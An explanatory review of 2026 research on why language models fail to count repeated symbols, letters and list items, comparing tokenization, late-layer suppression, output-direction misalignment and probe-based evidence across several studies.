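Writing items out helps a model count things it can name one by one, such as records about different cities, but helps much less when the items are identical. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 language models strings of one repeated symbol with a delimiter between the copies. For each model, they found the length up to which it gave the exact count most of the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

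Accuracy usually collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change from turning on reasoning was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. The limit also depended on the symbols. One frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did.

Current frontier models therefore count short lists well and lose track of long ones. Most studies of the cause use smaller open-weight models, which fail on much shorter inputs. Something could go wrong at several points:

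- The tokens may hide the letters that the model has to count.
- The model may never form a count.
- It may form a count that is too imprecise to give the right whole number.
- It may form an accurate count and lose it before the output.

Several studies from 2026 favour the last explanation, because probes can read the right count from the activations of models that answer wrongly.

### Do tokens hide the letters?

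A model may receive "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and the input doesn't include their spelling. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives this as the reason GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in words from a set of 7,790.

Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a word's letter count is the sum of its tokens' counts. In "strawberry", "str" has one r, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, which makes three. A model could learn how many of each letter every token contains and add up the relevant numbers.

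Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested how much the division into tokens matters. They asked seven models about strings of 4 to 10 characters, drawn from a pool of 175,000. On average the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o did best with 89%. The researchers then correlated correct answers with properties of the string:

| Property | Average correlation with a correct letter count |
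|---|---|
| True count | −0.31 |
| Length of the string | −0.21 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 |

Tokenization mattered more when the model had to locate a letter than when it had to count it. Average accuracy was 44% for a letter's first position and 32% for its last, and models did worse if the letter was inside a long token. This makes sense, because counting a letter requires knowing only which letters are in each token, while locating it also requires knowing their order.

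These correlations can't show how much tokenization harms the models overall, because the models received every string as tokens. The study compares different ways of splitting strings into tokens, not tokens with letters. If having to learn spelling indirectly made models worse by the same amount on every string, the correlations wouldn't show it.

The models in that study are also old now. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models answered the strawberry question correctly by November 2025 but still failed on some hand-picked variations. Gemini, for example, failed when the word had an extra r and the prompt included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question. If they did, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

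### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for letter counts inside Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's next token was its answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 test prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while Llama base models gave all three answers about equally often.

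For each letter and each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the count and tested it on words it had not seen. At the last token of the word, probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were more than 90% accurate on single tokens in the early layers, but always below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. So the models had learned much about how their tokens are spelled, but some of this information was lost before they answered.

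It is less clear whether the models had formed the count that the prompt asked for. Each probe was trained for one letter, and a linear probe can add up the features it reads. If the activations record which letters a word contains, the probe may be doing the counting itself. Probing for letters that the prompt doesn't mention could test this. If their counts were equally easy to read, the probes would be finding general information about spelling.

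Datta and colleagues looked for where the answer went wrong using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers. They took about 100 prompts that the model got wrong and tracked the gap between the probabilities of its answer and the right one. The gap grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward layer added about 4 percentage points, the final attention heads 9 and the final feed-forward layer 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final feed-forward layer added about 7.5 points and the other late components almost nothing. The researchers call these components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the right answer.

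However, a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean suppression. Suppose the last layer raises the probability of a wrong "1" from 5% to 50% and the probability of the correct "2" from 5% to 30%. The gap grows by 20 points even though the correct answer has become six times as likely. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap is always positive by the end.

Activation patching gave little further support. Patching between pairs of prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is" restored the right answer only slightly, usually by less than 5%, and the effects were scattered over many attention layers. Patching one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the answer 10 to 15% worse, which is consistent with suppression. The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers. The pairs included only prompts on which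 the model already favoured the right answer, so the results describe its successes better than its failures.

The obvious next test would be to ablate the suspected components and see whether the right count returns. Datta and colleagues didn't do this, but Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, did so for a different task. The prompts asked how often "apple" occurred in a list of apples with only spaces between them. For ten apples, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. In each model, the logit lens pointed to a late feed-forward layer that replaced another number with the wrong answer. Ablating that layer had these effects:

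| True count | 1B model, output set to zero | 3B model, output set to zero | 3B model, output set to an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the smaller model, ablation corrected no wrong answers and made the correct answer for eight apples wrong. In the larger model, replacing the layer's output with an average brought every answer to within one of the true count. That average came from lists of ten different words, for which the model answers 11, so it may have pushed some answers towards 11. But the answers still ranged from 8 to 14 and rose with the true count, so most of the information about the count must have come from elsewhere in the model.

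This is the best evidence so far that a late component can override a usable count, but it comes from one model and one format. The same model counted ten apples correctly without any ablation when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them.

### Does the count point in the wrong direction?

Another proposed cause is the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final activations. If a change in the count moves the activations perpendicular to the rows for the digits, the digits' logits stay the same.

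Garcia (2026) argues in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* that this is why models miscount. The main experiments gave Qwen3-8B short passages followed by questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the rows for number tokens. Their average cosine was 0.016 (1 would mean parallel), about the same as the 0.013 for random directions. Counts were also readable but poorly aligned in Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B.

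Garcia then tried two repairs. One retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 weights. The other used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, to adjust the query and value matrices in every attention layer.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Best-scoring digit is right | Best-scoring token is right | Right in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0% | 7.2% |
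| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0% |
| Attention adjusted with LoRA | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's rounded count used as the answer | 98.7% | Not measured | 96.0% |

The 83.1% is for a mixture of three tasks, and LoRA models trained only to count things in passages scored 95 to 97% in free generation. Retraining the nine rows worked better on easier tasks, raising the first measure from 49% to 98% for counting characters and from 58% to 99% for list length.

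The repaired rows made no difference in free generation because the model started its answers with phrases such as "Let's see" rather than a digit. The original model did this too, and on all 600 test prompts the highest-scoring token was not a digit. With a chat prompt and room to reason, the original model got 91% of answers right. So the low baselines in the table are partly a result of requiring the model to answer immediately with a digit.

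Garcia's results also weaken the geometric explanation. On 540 more natural prompts, such as short stories and shopping lists, Qwen3-8B gave the right count 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was 0.015. Poor alignment can't explain the model's failures if alignment is equally poor when it succeeds. Even when the cosine is small, the effect on the output can be large if activations vary a lot along the direction that encodes the count. The probe in Garcia's interventions also read from layer 2 of 36, and later layers can move the count into a new direction before it reaches the output.

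The repairs don't show where the fault is either. Retraining nine rows amounts to fitting a new linear classifier to the final activations and connecting it to the output. Its success confirms that the activations contain information about the count, which the probe had already shown, but it doesn't show that the old rows caused the errors.

LoRA has a similar problem, because it can teach the model a better way to count instead of uncovering a count it already had. In a comparison with one training run each, adjusting only the feed-forward layers gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, while adjusting the query and value matrices gave 63.5%. Garcia prefers the query and value matrices because adjusting them left the right digit ranked 9th in the vocabulary at the last layer, compared with 3,384th for the feed-forward version. Adjusting only the key matrices ranked the right digit first but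 gave only 49.5% accuracy, so this ranking is a poor guide to which repair works.

### Do all models miscount for the same reason?

Datta and colleagues and Garcia each propose one explanation for several model families. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, argue against this. They gave seven chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. The models made different kinds of mistakes:

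| Model | Typical mistake | Accuracy on lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy on 11, 13 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Gives a nearby even number for an odd length | 40 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Same | 39 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Same | 36 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Same | 24 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Same, but less often | 10 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | Gives one of a few mid-sized numbers | 5 points, not clearly different from zero |
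| Llama 3.1 70B | Gives too small a number | −24 points |

Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, usually answering twelve. The model already preferred even numbers before it was trained to follow instructions, and that training strengthened the preference. The patterns don't simply follow model families, since the smaller Gemma 2 9B tends to give one fixed number for longer lists.

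The number of tokens per item doesn't explain these mistakes. All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings split into about four times as many tokens. The strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Ait Hou and colleagues agree with the other two studies that a model often still encodes the right count when it answers wrongly. In those cases, a probe on the model's last layer gave the right length 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But Ait Hou and colleagues disagree that one mechanism or one repair applies to every model.

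Researchers tested this by multiplying the output of a late feed-forward layer by −0.5, which reverses its sign and halves its size. They chose the layer using half of the failures on odd lengths and measured the result on the other half. The change corrected 20% of the failures in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. An earlier trial had suggested a rate of 69% for Gemma, but it used only eight selected failures, too few to give a reliable estimate.

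Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right. The researchers also tried shifting activations from the average for the wrong count towards the average for the right one. The best versions corrected between 28% and 43% of failures in the three models, but in Gemma, accuracy on a sample of lists it had counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a late component found in one model plays the same role in another. The failures could still share a root cause. If the count only weakly influences the output, each model may default to numbers it already tends to produce, and the same weakness would then lead to different mistakes. Ait Hou and colleagues also didn't test Garcia's repairs or explain what causes the errors in OLMo and Llama.

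The three models asked to list the items before answering, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B, each got at least 97% right. Most of these items were different words, unlike Dai and Fan's repeated symbols, so a model could keep track of which ones it had already listed.

### Does the answer depend on the count that a probe reads?

All of these explanations start from a probe that finds the right count, but the model may not use that count, and the probe may be detecting something else. Each additional apple in Venkatesh's lists makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe could be detecting the position of the last token. The same problem affects the common-word lists of Ait Hou and colleagues. Garcia varied passage length separately from the count, so that probe is less likely to be detecting position.

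Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 9.9 for all the longer lists, so it was not reading a general counter that keeps rising with the length of the list.

A high R² can also hide errors that matter for counting. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of about 0.26, so rounding usually gives the right answer. For counts from 1 to 100, the same R² means a typical error of 2.9.

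Interventions provide better evidence, but they vary in what they establish. Datta and colleagues patched activations but did not remove the components they blame for the errors. Garcia changed the answers by training new weights. Venkatesh and Ait Hou and colleagues altered existing components. This is a more direct test, but it restored correct answers only in some models and on some lists.

Dai and Fan tested whether six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters use the count that a probe can read from their activations. At the final token of the prompt, they moved the activations along the probe's direction so that the probe would read a different count. The models' answers almost never changed. When the researchers instead copied the entire final-layer activations from another prompt, the first token of that prompt's answer transferred, even when they reset the readable count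 to its original value. The output therefore didn't depend on the count that the probe read at the final token.

Shifting the readable count earlier in the prompt did change the answers in three of the six models, when Dai and Fan shifted it at the items' positions in the middle layers. Replacing the activations of the last few items with those from another list also carried over that list's count.

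For long lists, the right count is not even inside the model. When lists were short enough for a model to count, rounding the early-layer readout gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time. Beyond that length, the readout in the earliest layer probed still rose with the true count, but more slowly, and the readout in the last layer fell. No probe recovered the exact count at any of the places checked. In these failures, the count seems to start out imprecise and get worse on its way to the output.

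Some errors in frontier models don't fit that description. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. It made the same mistake in 31 of 62 errors when it had to write the number in words, so the problem wasn't in writing the digits. Gemini reasons before it answers and may have lost the hundred in its reasoning text.
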